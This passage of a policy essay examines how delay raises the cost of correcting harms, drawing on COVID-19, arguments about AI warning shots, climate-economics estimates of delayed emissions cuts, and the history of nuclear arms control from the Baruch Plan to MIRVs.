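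COVID-19 had a delay of this kind. Wood and colleagues use infection-to-death times with a median of about 23 days. At England's early growth rate, infections multiplied more than eightyfold in that time. The increase was smaller for the first deaths, because in a growing epidemic these come disproportionately from people who died quickly. Still, a minister who judged the epidemic by its death toll would have greatly underestimated its size.

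Harm can also be large in total but too small in each place to cause alarm. Leaded petrol lowered many children's IQs by a few points each, and no family could have traced the loss to petrol. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on AI policy, Anton Leicht expects job losses from AI to follow this pattern. Consulting and software firms would hire slightly fewer people each year, online platforms would offer a little less work, and new companies would create fewer jobs. The losses in any single month would be too small to make headlines. By the time enough people had lost work to form a political force, the damage that policy could have prevented would already have happened.

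A third kind of harm grows more likely without becoming more visible. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in its first year, and the chance doubles every year. By the sixth year it is 3.2%, yet there is still about a 94% chance that no disaster has happened in those six years. Anyone who judges the technology by its accident record will probably see six years without a disaster and may well conclude that it is getting safer. The only evidence of rising danger would be near-misses and test results. Leicht argues that near-misses have hardly any political effect because, although they are useful in presentations, they rarely reach the national news.

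### Can a government count on a wake-up call?

Many people in AI policy accept that their proposals are politically impossible today and expect an AI-driven shock to change that. Leicht thinks it is unwise to rely on this, because a shock of a useful size may never come. If safeguards stop casual misuse but not determined groups, the small incidents that might have served as warnings will not happen, and the first visible attack could be very large.

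A shock can also happen without anybody connecting it to AI. After a major cyberattack, the public would first see failing power grids and ransom demands, and would only learn much later, if at all, how the attackers had written their code. The likely response would be stronger firewalls, which may be sensible but wouldn't change the AI models. He thinks the same is true of engineered diseases, because a pathogen spreads much faster than information about its origin. He notes that serious discussion of a possible laboratory leak of COVID-19 began only years after the pandemic had done its damage.

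His last worry is that the first shock will concern the wrong problem. Developers work hardest to prevent the gravest harms, so a lesser one may slip through, such as a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Legislators would then write laws about faked videos and parties would take fixed positions, which would be harder to change when a more relevant shock came later. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications of the 1930s. France took the German threat seriously but built for the previous war, and in 1940 German forces went around the line. The refinery deaths of 1924 fit this worry fairly well, since they drew attention to poisoned workers when the larger danger was in the exhaust.

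The contrary view is that warning shots do come and change policy. Americans knew in general terms about Soviet nuclear weapons and missiles before October 1957, but it took the launch of the Sputnik satellite that month to alarm them. Within a year, Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into schools and universities, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to much stricter nuclear safety standards. Leicht does not deny that shocks can change policy, but he objects to depending on them. He wants policy organisations to get better at quickly tracing harm to AI and to form alliances with groups such as trade unions, which a shock over jobs would bring into the debate.

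History supports the optimists' view that shocks change policy, but it is much weaker evidence that they come in time. People remember Sputnik and Chernobyl because governments reacted to them, and forget the incidents that changed nothing. It is also uncertain which way a shock will push policy. Sputnik made the United States speed up its technology, and a frightening demonstration of AI could have the same effect if politicians took it as proof that a rival was ahead. A warning shot is useful if it comes before the problem passes the starting size, or if earlier preparation has made the policy lag short enough. Of these, a government can influence only the policy lag.

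### Where the arithmetic fails

Nothing doubles forever, and the formula gives a false deadline if growth stops below *C*. In the usual model of growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the problem has reached. In the example, a harm that will stop by itself at 80 can be contained at any time. But at size 0.39, when the work would have to begin, its growth rate is only half a percent lower than that of a harm that will never stop, so no real data could distinguish the two that early.

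An epidemic's ceiling, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, can depend heavily on details that are easy to leave out. If everyone is about equally likely to catch and pass on the disease, it infects most of the population. If people vary widely, those most at risk catch it first, and the spread slows sooner. Wood and colleagues give a formula for this effect. For a disease that each patient initially passes to three others, the age differences assumed in British official models imply that nearly nine in ten people eventually catch it. The larger variation that Wood and colleagues consider realistic for England and Scotland implies about half.

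A second difficulty is deciding what to measure. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, doubling about every five or six months. That growth is steady, but computing power is only an input. They stress that the specific abilities a model gains from more computing power are hard to predict and can appear suddenly, so we can't use its doubling time to estimate how fast harm will grow.

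False alarms are the larger problem for anyone who wants to act at size 0.39, because many small problems never become big ones. If one in fifty reached 100, a government that acted on every one would make 49 unnecessary interventions for each useful one. On cost alone, this would be worthwhile only if late correction cost more than fifty times as much as early correction. The Californian weeds easily meet that condition, since the largest infestations cost several hundred times as much as the smallest. But an unnecessary rule, unlike unnecessary weeding, can deprive people of a useful technology.

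Waiting to learn more would reduce the false alarms, but fast growth limits how much a government can learn. According to *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, holding a measure in reserve while studying a disease is sometimes the best choice, but an epidemic that grows as quickly as COVID-19 did at first leaves effectively no time to learn before deciding. Kolt and colleagues add that the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before a disease has crossed it, when officials know the least about the disease, and may achieve little by the time they know a lot.

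*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a way to choose warning signs before anything has gone wrong. Experts first list the technical milestones that might lead to some major change, such as AI that can do most human work. They then draw a diagram showing how the milestones depend on each other. Milestones that many others depend on become the "canaries", and reaching one is a signal to begin public debate and closer regulation. In the formula, an earlier sign replaces the size at which the public notices a problem. The method is a prototype, and its value depends on the experts drawing the right diagram for a technology that does not exist yet.

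## How much does delay cost in climate policy?

Economists have probably done more work on the cost of delay for climate change than for any other problem. Carbon dioxide (CO2) builds up in the air, so a government that postpones cutting emissions has to start from a higher concentration. *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, separates two costs of delay. The first is the damage from additional warming if governments let their climate target slip, and the second is the added expense of cutting emissions faster if they keep it. Delay would probably bring some of both.

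For the first cost, the Council used DICE, a model of the world economy and climate built by the economist William Nordhaus. Letting warming settle at 3 °C above pre-industrial levels instead of 2 °C would cost an extra 0.9% of world output every year. In 2014, 0.9% of US output was about $150 billion. A fourth degree would add another 1.2% of world output a year. These figures come from a single model, and Nordhaus stressed how uncertain they are.

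### Why later cuts have to be steeper

The second cost arises because CO2 accumulates. Warming depends roughly on the total CO2 emitted to date, so a temperature limit works like a fixed budget for emissions. At the start of 2018, the world could emit about another 1,500 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying below 2 °C, according to figures from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tabulated in Goulder (2020). It was then emitting 42 billion tonnes a year.

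Suppose emissions stay at *E* tonnes a year for *N* years and then fall in a straight line to zero. A straight-line fall emits half as much as constant emissions over the same period, so a budget of *B* tonnes leaves this much time for the phase-out:

years for the phase-out = 2 × B/E − 2 × N

Each year of delay shortens the time available to phase out emissions by two years. For 2 °C, the world had 71 years if it began in 2018, 51 if it waited ten years and 31 if it waited twenty. For 1.5 °C, the budget was only 580 billion tonnes of CO2, and waiting ten years would cut the phase-out from 28 years to less than eight.

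Faster cuts cost more per tonne because people make the cheap cuts first. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, fitted a curve to estimates from the consultancy McKinsey. On their curve, the last tonne costs about $17 when the world cuts emissions by 30% and about $92 when it cuts them by 60%. The total cost of the 60% cut is more than ten times that of the 30% cut. If emissions would otherwise stay level, cutting them by 30% in each of two decades avoids as much CO2 as doing nothing in the first decade and cutting 60% in the second, at about a fifth of the cost. This comparison leaves out interest and any fall in the price of technology, both of which would narrow the gap.

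Delaying emissions cuts also saves little compared with the later cost. In a simple model in *Economics of limiting cumulative CO2 emissions* (2017), putting off the early cuts saves at most 0.1% of world output at first, but meeting the same carbon budget later costs several percent of output. In *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018), a year's delay raises the cost by a larger percentage the closer the deadline is.

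### Plants that are already running

If a coal plant emits 4 million tonnes a year and runs for 40 years, opening it commits the world to 160 million tonnes of emissions. This is called *carbon lock-in*. Because of sunk costs, existing equipment largely determines future emissions unless a government makes the owners close it early.

The budget formula gives a rough date after which lock-in means the budget can't be met without closing plants that still work. If all emissions came from equipment that lasts 40 years, with equal numbers of every age, and everyone stopped building it, emissions would fall in a straight line to zero over 40 years without anyone scrapping equipment early. The 2 °C budget has room for this phase-out if it starts by late 2033. After that, each year of delay means closing more working plants. The date moves to late 2025 if the climate's sensitivity to CO2 is at the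 high end of the range in Goulder's table, and to 2046 if it is at the low end. For 1.5 °C, the date had already passed in 2018. Real equipment lasts anywhere from a few years to a century, so these dates are only illustrations, but the change from retiring plants to scrapping them would still be sudden.

*The Costs of Delay*, from the American think tank Energy Innovation, compares two routes to net-zero emissions in the United States by 2050, one starting in 2021 and the other in 2030. The later start raises total spending on equipment, operation and fuel by nearly three quarters, partly because companies would keep buying fossil-fuel plants in the meantime and then have to retire them early.

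### Where the 40% figure comes from

The best-known estimate of the second cost is the Council's average of 40% per decade. The Council collected 16 studies with a total of 106 pairs of computer simulations. Both simulations in a pair had the same climate target, but emissions cuts began later in one of them. Climate damage was therefore roughly the same in both, and the difference in cost measured the cost of delay.

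The main analysis used only 58 of the 106 pairs. The Council left out pairs in which delay raised costs by more than 400%, to limit the effect of outliers, and pairs in which the model couldn't meet the target. A straight line fitted to the remaining pairs showed costs rising by 37% per decade of delay. Adjusting for how strict the target was and whether some countries started on time raised this to 41%, which the Council adopted. Adjusting for differences between the models as well gave 56%. For the loosest targets, the figure was about 24%. These are percentages of the original cost and do not compound, so at 41% per decade, two decades of delay add about 82%.

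Estimates from single studies vary far more than this. Luderer and colleagues, one of the Council's sources, used three models to estimate the extra cost of delaying action from 2010 to 2020 under a strict target. The results ranged from 50% to 700%. If rich countries started on time and the others joined in 2020, the extra cost ranged from zero to about 200%.

In a few pairs, delay saved money. The Council attributes this to a difference in method. Some models search for the cheapest path to the target, and in these delay can never lower the cost, because it only removes options. Other models find a path that meets the target but may not be the cheapest, so a later start can happen to cost less. Because the first kind of model cannot show savings from delay, we learn little from its finding that delay raises costs and more from the size of the increase.

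The impossible targets matter more because they are the cases in which delay did the most harm, and the average leaves them out because they have no cost estimate. In one comparison of ten models, two of the three that included a technology for drawing CO2 out of the air could meet the strictest target after a delay, but none of the seven without it could. When the Council counted impossible targets as cost increases of at least 400%, its estimates went up. However, "impossible" means only that the model's assumptions about technology rule the target out. The 58 pairs also come from a small group of models that several studies share, so they are much weaker evidence than 58 independent measurements. I would trust an estimate of "tens of percent per decade", but not a more precise figure.

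### Adding the damage and the risk

Daniel and colleagues set no climate target. They borrowed from finance and modeled CO2 in the atmosphere as an asset that loses money. In the model, society does not know how much harm warming will do and learns more at fixed dates, beginning in 2030. Bad news costs more when it comes late because less time remains to respond, so cutting emissions early is partly insurance.

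To estimate the cost of delay, they blocked all cuts during the first years of the model. They then calculated how much extra consumption people would need in those years to be as well off as under the best policy from the start. A five-year delay required an extra 11% of consumption in each year, a ten-year delay 23%, and a fifteen-year delay 36%. Each additional year of delay raises the yearly compensation by about 2.3 percentage points and also means people need it for longer. The total therefore rises roughly with the square of the delay, from about $1 trillion for one year to $24 trillion for five and $100 trillion for ten.

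*The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, a later draft by Daniel, Litterman and colleagues, puts the loss from a ten-year delay at about 4% of consumption in each year of the delay, or $3.6 trillion a year. That is roughly a sixth of the 2019 percentage for a delay of the same length, which supports the 2019 paper's warning that its results were very sensitive to the inputs. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer et al., 2024) rebuilt the model with newer IPCC data and still found a case for deep near-term emissions cuts, so the case for acting early looks more reliable than any particular estimate of the cost of delay.

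The draft's most useful result for governments is that cutting emissions by about 30%, roughly half the best rate, avoids about two thirds of the loss from doing nothing. This needs a carbon price of about $63 a tonne in 2025, compared with $190 for the full policy. Goulder makes the related point that a clumsier policy passed now can cost less than a better one passed later. For example, if the best policy would cost 100 today but can't pass for ten years, it will cost 141 by the time it starts, at the Council's rate of increase, compared with 120 for a clumsier policy that can pass now.

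The percentages in these studies can't be compared directly, because they are shares of different things.

| Estimate | Climate target | What it counts | Share of what | Ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Same with and without delay | Cost of cutting emissions | That cost | 41% |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2019 | None | Damage, risk and cost of cuts | Consumption in each year of delay | 23% |
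| Daniel and colleagues, later draft | None | Damage, risk and cost of cuts | Consumption in each year of delay | 4% |

If meeting a target costs 1% of world output, a 41% increase adds 0.4 percentage points, so the Council's figure is the smallest of the three in money, although it looks like the largest. The 23% figure comes from converting all the harm from delay into compensation that people would receive within ten years, even though most of the harm comes later, some of it centuries later. It does not mean that living standards would fall by a quarter during the delay.

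### The case for starting slowly

In 2006 the British government published a review by the economist Nicholas Stern that called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that most economic models supported a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and sharp ones later. He argued that a society should first invest in factories, education and research, including research into clean energy, while these earn high returns, so that it is richer and better equipped when it makes the expensive cuts. According to the Carbon Tax Center's *Is the Rift Between Nordhaus and Stern Evaporating With Rising Temperatures* (2014), Nordhaus's 2008 book proposed a starting price of only about $8 per short ton of CO2, which would take two decades to double.

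Much of the disagreement comes down to the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits. The usual formula is:

discount rate = ρ + σ × g

Here *g* is the annual growth rate of consumption, σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ discounts the welfare of later generations simply because they come later. Nordhaus's later settings of 1.5% for ρ, 2 for σ and 2% for *g* give a rate of 5.5%. Stern's settings of 0.1% for ρ and 1 for σ, with the same growth, give 2.1%. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth less than $5 today at the first rate and about $125 at the second.

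Nordhaus thought Stern's discount rate led to absurd results. Suppose a quirk of the climate would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. By Nordhaus's calculation, Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He also pointed out that in one of the review's high-damage scenarios, losses are below 1% of output in 2050 and 2.9% in 2100; the alarming averages come from later centuries.

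This is a serious objection to Stern's numbers, but investing elsewhere helps the victims of warming only if somebody makes the investment and the returns reach them. Newer research also weakens the case for a low starting price. Dietz and Venmans (2017) found that most economic models had greatly overestimated the lag between emissions and warming. Because cuts made now prevent damage almost immediately, they concluded that the carbon price should start relatively high and rise relatively fast. Nordhaus had argued for a modest near-term tax for decades before he re-examined the estimate behind it (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why a climate economist is giving carbon's 'social cost' a second look*).

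Economists also disagree about whether the carbon price should rise or fall after it is introduced. In the 2019 model, it mostly falls as uncertainty clears up and technology improves. *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, by Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen, argues instead that the price should rise because damage grows with the economy, and that learning more about the damage only slows the rise.

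The ramp still means acting now. Nordhaus wrote that Stern's results were right in sign if not in size, and he wanted a carbon price straight away. The Council says that the cheapest path usually starts with a low price that rises later. Its 40% figure compares a ramp that starts now with one that starts late and has to climb faster. *The Economic Consequences of Delay in U.S. Climate Policy* makes the same comparison for the United States. It compares an immediate carbon tax of $15, rising 4% a year above inflation, with later and generally higher taxes. According to the Council, the delayed versions cost more.

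### Waiting for clean energy to get cheaper

A better argument for waiting is that clean energy keeps getting cheaper. Goulder accepts that delay gives inventors time to find cheaper ways of cutting emissions. He thinks this offsets only part of the cost of delay, though he says nobody can quantify how much. Most of the Council's models already assume that technology improves, and delay still raises costs in them. But its studies date from 2007 to 2014, so they don't reflect later falls in the price of solar panels and batteries. To cancel a 41% penalty over ten years, the cost of cutting emissions would have to fall at least 3.4% a year faster than the models assumed. The true threshold is higher, because cheaper technology would also reduce costs for governments that start on time.

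That calculation assumes that prices fall on their own. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which the fall depends on policy. Scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and each new invention builds on earlier ones in the same field. Dirty technology starts with the larger market and the better machines, so without a policy scientists keep improving it. Research raises productivity by 2% a year in whichever field they choose. Ten years of delay therefore leave dirty technology 22% further ahead, and clean research needs another ten years to make that up.

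A carbon tax combined with a subsidy for clean research reverses this. Once clean technology is good enough, scientists choose it for their own profit and the government can end the subsidy. A tax alone can also work, but it has to be much harsher. In one version of the model, the initial tax has to be 40 times higher.

How much delay costs in the model depends mainly on how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy. If replacement is very easy, research should switch to clean technology at once under either Stern's discount rate or Nordhaus's. In that case, with Stern's rate, a ten-year delay costs as much as losing 8.5% of consumption in every period. Gradualism is the best policy in the model only if replacement is harder and the discount rate is Nordhaus's. The best policy then waits about 50 years before moving research to clean technology. Temperatures climb for some 300 years and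 come close to the level that the model treats as a disaster.

There is real-world evidence that prices and regulation influence what people invent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by David Popp of American patents from 1970 to 1994, which found that energy prices affected how many energy-saving inventions people patented. Popp also found that the US limits on sulphur dioxide from coal plants, passed in 1990, led to inventions that made the pollution cheaper to remove. A single country can still gain by waiting while others pay for the early, expensive years of a technology, but the world as a whole can't gain this way because there is nobody else to pay.

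### Which parts apply to other technologies

The budget arithmetic works because CO2 accumulates. Even if all emissions stopped today, Goulder writes, concentrations would take one to three centuries to return to pre-industrial levels. Local air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide last only days, so a government that acts ten years late allows ten more years of harm but faces no larger task than before. Delay makes another technology harder to correct if each year of use leaves behind something that must be dealt with later, such as long-lived equipment, a persistent chemical or copies that nobody can recall.

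Governments also know which way climate policy should go. Economists argue about how fast emissions should fall, but hardly any think they should rise. A government that acts too early wastes some money but still moves in the right direction. The gases that damaged the ozone layer likewise accumulated, and the remedy was to stop making them. When officials don't know which version of a technology is safer, an early rule may entrench the wrong one, so they have to weigh that risk against the harm from delay.

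An essay in Resources, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, compares climate change with AI. Its author argues that both pose global and possibly irreversible risks, but that the worst risks from AI could arrive within years instead of decades. A shorter timescale would make each year of delay matter more. But AI risk has no unit like the tonne of CO2, and no agreed limit on how many units are safe, so nobody can calculate a figure like the Council's 40% for AI.

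## What does the history of nuclear arms control show about timing?

Delay in climate policy raises the cost every year, but in nuclear arms control a single successful test could rule out one kind of agreement, because the country that ran it would not give up the result and its rival would not accept staying behind. The danger was also clear without decades of data, because Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb did. A failure to act early therefore can't be blamed on missing evidence of harm.

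Supporters of early action say governments missed three chances: to put atomic energy under an international body in 1946, to leave the hydrogen bomb untested in 1952, and to ban missiles with several separately aimed warheads around 1970. Whether any of these chances was real is disputed, and the answer is probably different for each.

### International control, 1945–46

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists in Chicago sent a warning to the US War Department. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb. Their warning, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), predicted that without an international agreement an arms race would start in earnest no later than the morning after America first showed that it had the weapon. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome its head start, and eight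 to ten to draw level. Secrecy would not help for long because physicists everywhere knew the basic science.

The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, before using it on Japan. They thought a surprise attack would make it very hard to convince anyone to trust America to help abolish the weapon. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers were not persuaded, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

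The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans and much sooner than most officials had expected. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that one American war plan assumed the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to an automobile.

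In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how international control of atomic energy could work. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants wanted a workable plan before the arms race gained too much momentum to stop. They first considered inspection and concluded unanimously that it would fail by itself. Making fuel for power and making explosives for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant would also need about 300 inspectors.

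Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any mine or enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for. This could work because uranium is the only natural material that sustains a chain reaction. The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages. The consultants admitted that the first disclosures might save a capable rival as much as one year of a five-year effort, but they expected the American monopoly to end anyway.

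President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch changed it to leave ordinary mining and refining to private companies under licence, and he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. Baruch also wanted an early survey of uranium supplies. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a hidden American veto, since the United States would learn where Soviet uranium was before giving up much itself, and could then walk away.

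Williams (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary. Its best-known line about urgency, the easily misread "To delay may be to die," refers to the time needed to punish a violator (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946, transcript of the speech of 14 June 1946). Baruch estimated that a country could seize one of the Authority's plants and have a bomb within 12 months.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then discuss how to enforce the ban, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked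 them.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to reach agreement "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Many American officials saw the bomb as a substitute for the large army they were sending home. By mid-1946 Truman's administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Monitoring strict enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed Soviet targets to American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have rescued the plan, and that success would have required something like Stalin's death in late 1945 or equal military strength.

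The Soviet files mostly support this. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, from late 1946. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November, but this apparent concession came a few weeks after a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the country's position seemed weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have abandoned the programme.

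At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs and no other country had any, so changing course was still physically easy. Two governments were making public proposals, which made an agreement look possible, but neither expected the other to accept.

The sense that time was running out also led some people to a much worse idea, that America should threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe describe generals, journalists and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for this. America had too few bombs for this and knew too little about where the Soviet plants were, and its public was tired of war. Officials were also overconfident that the American monopoly would last a long time, which weakened the case for international control but probably weakened the case for a preventive war too.

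### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. In 1949, scientists advising the US government debated whether to develop one. Galison and Bernstein (1989) list military strategy, the balance with the Soviet Union and the scientists' own influence among the things at stake. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi suggested first trying for something like a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, and building the weapon only if that failed. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls this the neglected alternative, because both the bomb's supporters and its outright opponents ignored it.

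The idea came back in 1952, when the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer among the members, along with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the war. The first full test of a hydrogen device was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. The panel argued for postponing the test so that the next president could decide whether to propose that neither side test such a weapon.

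Vannevar Bush explained the reasoning in 1954, at the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance. He thought a promise not to test hydrogen bombs was the only agreement with Moscow that was possible at the time, because no country could rely on a bomb it had never exploded, and other countries would notice the explosion. The proposal also avoided the dispute over who would act first, which had defeated the Baruch Plan. At the time of the proposal, neither country had tested a hydrogen bomb, so both could stop at the same point without handing anything over.

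Bush somewhat overstated how easily violations of such a ban could be detected. Two weeks after the hydrogen test, the United States set off an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons. The Soviet Union's first device to use fusion, in August 1953, yielded about 400 kilotons. Analysts could not have told the two apart by the size of the blast alone, so they would have needed samples of the debris. Research and design work could also have continued under the ban. But a test in the megaton range would have been hard to hide.

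Officials readily refused to postpone the test. The surviving part of the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) shows that the department considered America's position in the UN disarmament talks unusually favourable and saw no necessary link between the election and the panel's work. In October a committee of senior officials rejected a postponement. Truman disliked testing so close to the election but did not order a delay, and the device exploded on schedule at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, with about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

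Postponing the American hydrogen bomb test by a few months would not have delayed a usable weapon by much. The test device weighed around 80 tons, too heavy for a practical weapon, and officials expected hydrogen bombs to enter the arsenal about 18 months after a successful test. The risk was that the Soviet Union would use the delay to catch up.

Nobody knows how Moscow would have responded, because neither government ever raised an alternative with the other, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The essay says that a great opportunity may have been missed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, disagreed, writing in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was well placed to know, but Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test, so if it had been postponed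 by six months, his successors would have decided how to respond. The chance of success therefore looks better in 1952 than in 1946, though probably still small.

### Missiles with several warheads

Early long-range missiles could each attack only one target. In the 1960s American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile hit several cities or missile silos. A small powered stage, or "bus", separates from the missile, changes course several times and releases a warhead on each new path.

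Putting several warheads on each missile increased the temptation to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left. With ten warheads per missile, 200 missiles can destroy all 1,000 silos, which leaves the attacker with 800. Each side then has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

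A ban on flight tests could have stopped MIRVs, which let one missile hit several targets, and other countries could have verified it without sending inspectors. The mechanism that released the warheads in space had to be accurate, and no military would have relied on it without many test flights. Radars and ships near the impact areas could track the warheads as they separated, and listening posts could pick up the missile's radio signals. Once the tests had succeeded, the same missile could carry one warhead or ten, and satellite images of its silo could not show how many.

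The United States first flew its MIRVs on 16 August 1968. On 21 August it was due to announce a summit with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic weapons, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the night before, and President Johnson called off the announcement. The talks began only in November 1969, by which time the American test programme was well advanced.

In April 1970 the American and Soviet delegations each proposed a ban on MIRVs that suited their own side. The Americans offered to stop testing and deploying MIRVs, but not producing them, and demanded inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, so this would have left only the Americans with a working one. The Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing, and nobody could have checked compliance with it. That same month the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution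 urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in June.

The SALT I agreements of May 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. MIRVs were therefore still allowed, although the US had justified them mainly as a way to get past Soviet missile defences, and the agreements removed much of that reason. Both governments expected to return to offensive weapons in a second round of talks. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study published that year, says that the future of the world may well depend on the outcome of those talks. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973.

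The launcher freeze held while the number of warheads rose steeply. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of more than 6,500. The Soviet Union eventually put up to ten on each of its 308 largest missiles, which were enough by themselves to worry American planners for the next fifteen years. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations for President Nixon, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets).

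### When outsiders can no longer check

The nuclear cases show another reason a technology can become harder to correct. A limit that outsiders can easily check at first may later become impossible to check, even if nobody's interests have changed.

| Weapon | What outsiders had to check early on | What they had to check later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | Whether a country was mining or enriching uranium outside the Authority | Whether its records of past production were complete |
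| Hydrogen bomb | Whether anyone had exploded one | How many each side had built and stored |
| MIRV | Whether a missile had released several warheads in flight | How many warheads each missile carried |

Abolishing the atomic bomb by treaty became harder as stockpiles grew, because the same percentage error in an audit could hide more bombs. Suppose auditors can trace a country's past production of bomb material to within 5%. In 1947, 5% of the American stock was less than one bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stock at more than 10,000 bombs by 1959, and 5% of that is over 500, enough to destroy any country. If that many could be hidden, a treaty abolishing the weapon would no longer make anyone feel safe. The Soviet government conceded in a disarmament proposal of May 1955 that a state could hide bombs from any system of international control.

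Negotiators later recovered part of their ability to verify warhead numbers. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as if it carried the largest number of warheads tested on that type. This avoided looking inside missiles, but it meant that a country could not take credit for removing warheads. The START treaty of 1991 let inspectors visit bases and check the warheads on selected missiles. Restoring verification took two decades and required the kind of access that Stalin had refused.

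### Agreements that came late

The treaties of the 1960s show that nuclear arms could still be limited after the early years. In the summer of 1961 the treaties seemed about to fail, and Bundy, in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, planned for President Kennedy to announce that no workable test ban was possible. Then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and in August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. By then each side had thousands of warheads or was well on the way to having them, along with laboratories and air forces that depended on the weapons.

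The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A technical panel had already studied this difference, and *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* treated America's ability to detect tests on its own separately from the cost of an international control network. The idea behind Bush's proposal was therefore sound enough to support a treaty eleven years later. By then a treaty could reduce radioactive fallout but not prevent the hydrogen bomb, and both countries conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

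The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is even stronger evidence that acting late can work. Five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons by then. The treaty let them keep their arsenals for the time being and called on all other countries not to acquire any. In March 1963, Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine, only five more than when he spoke. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

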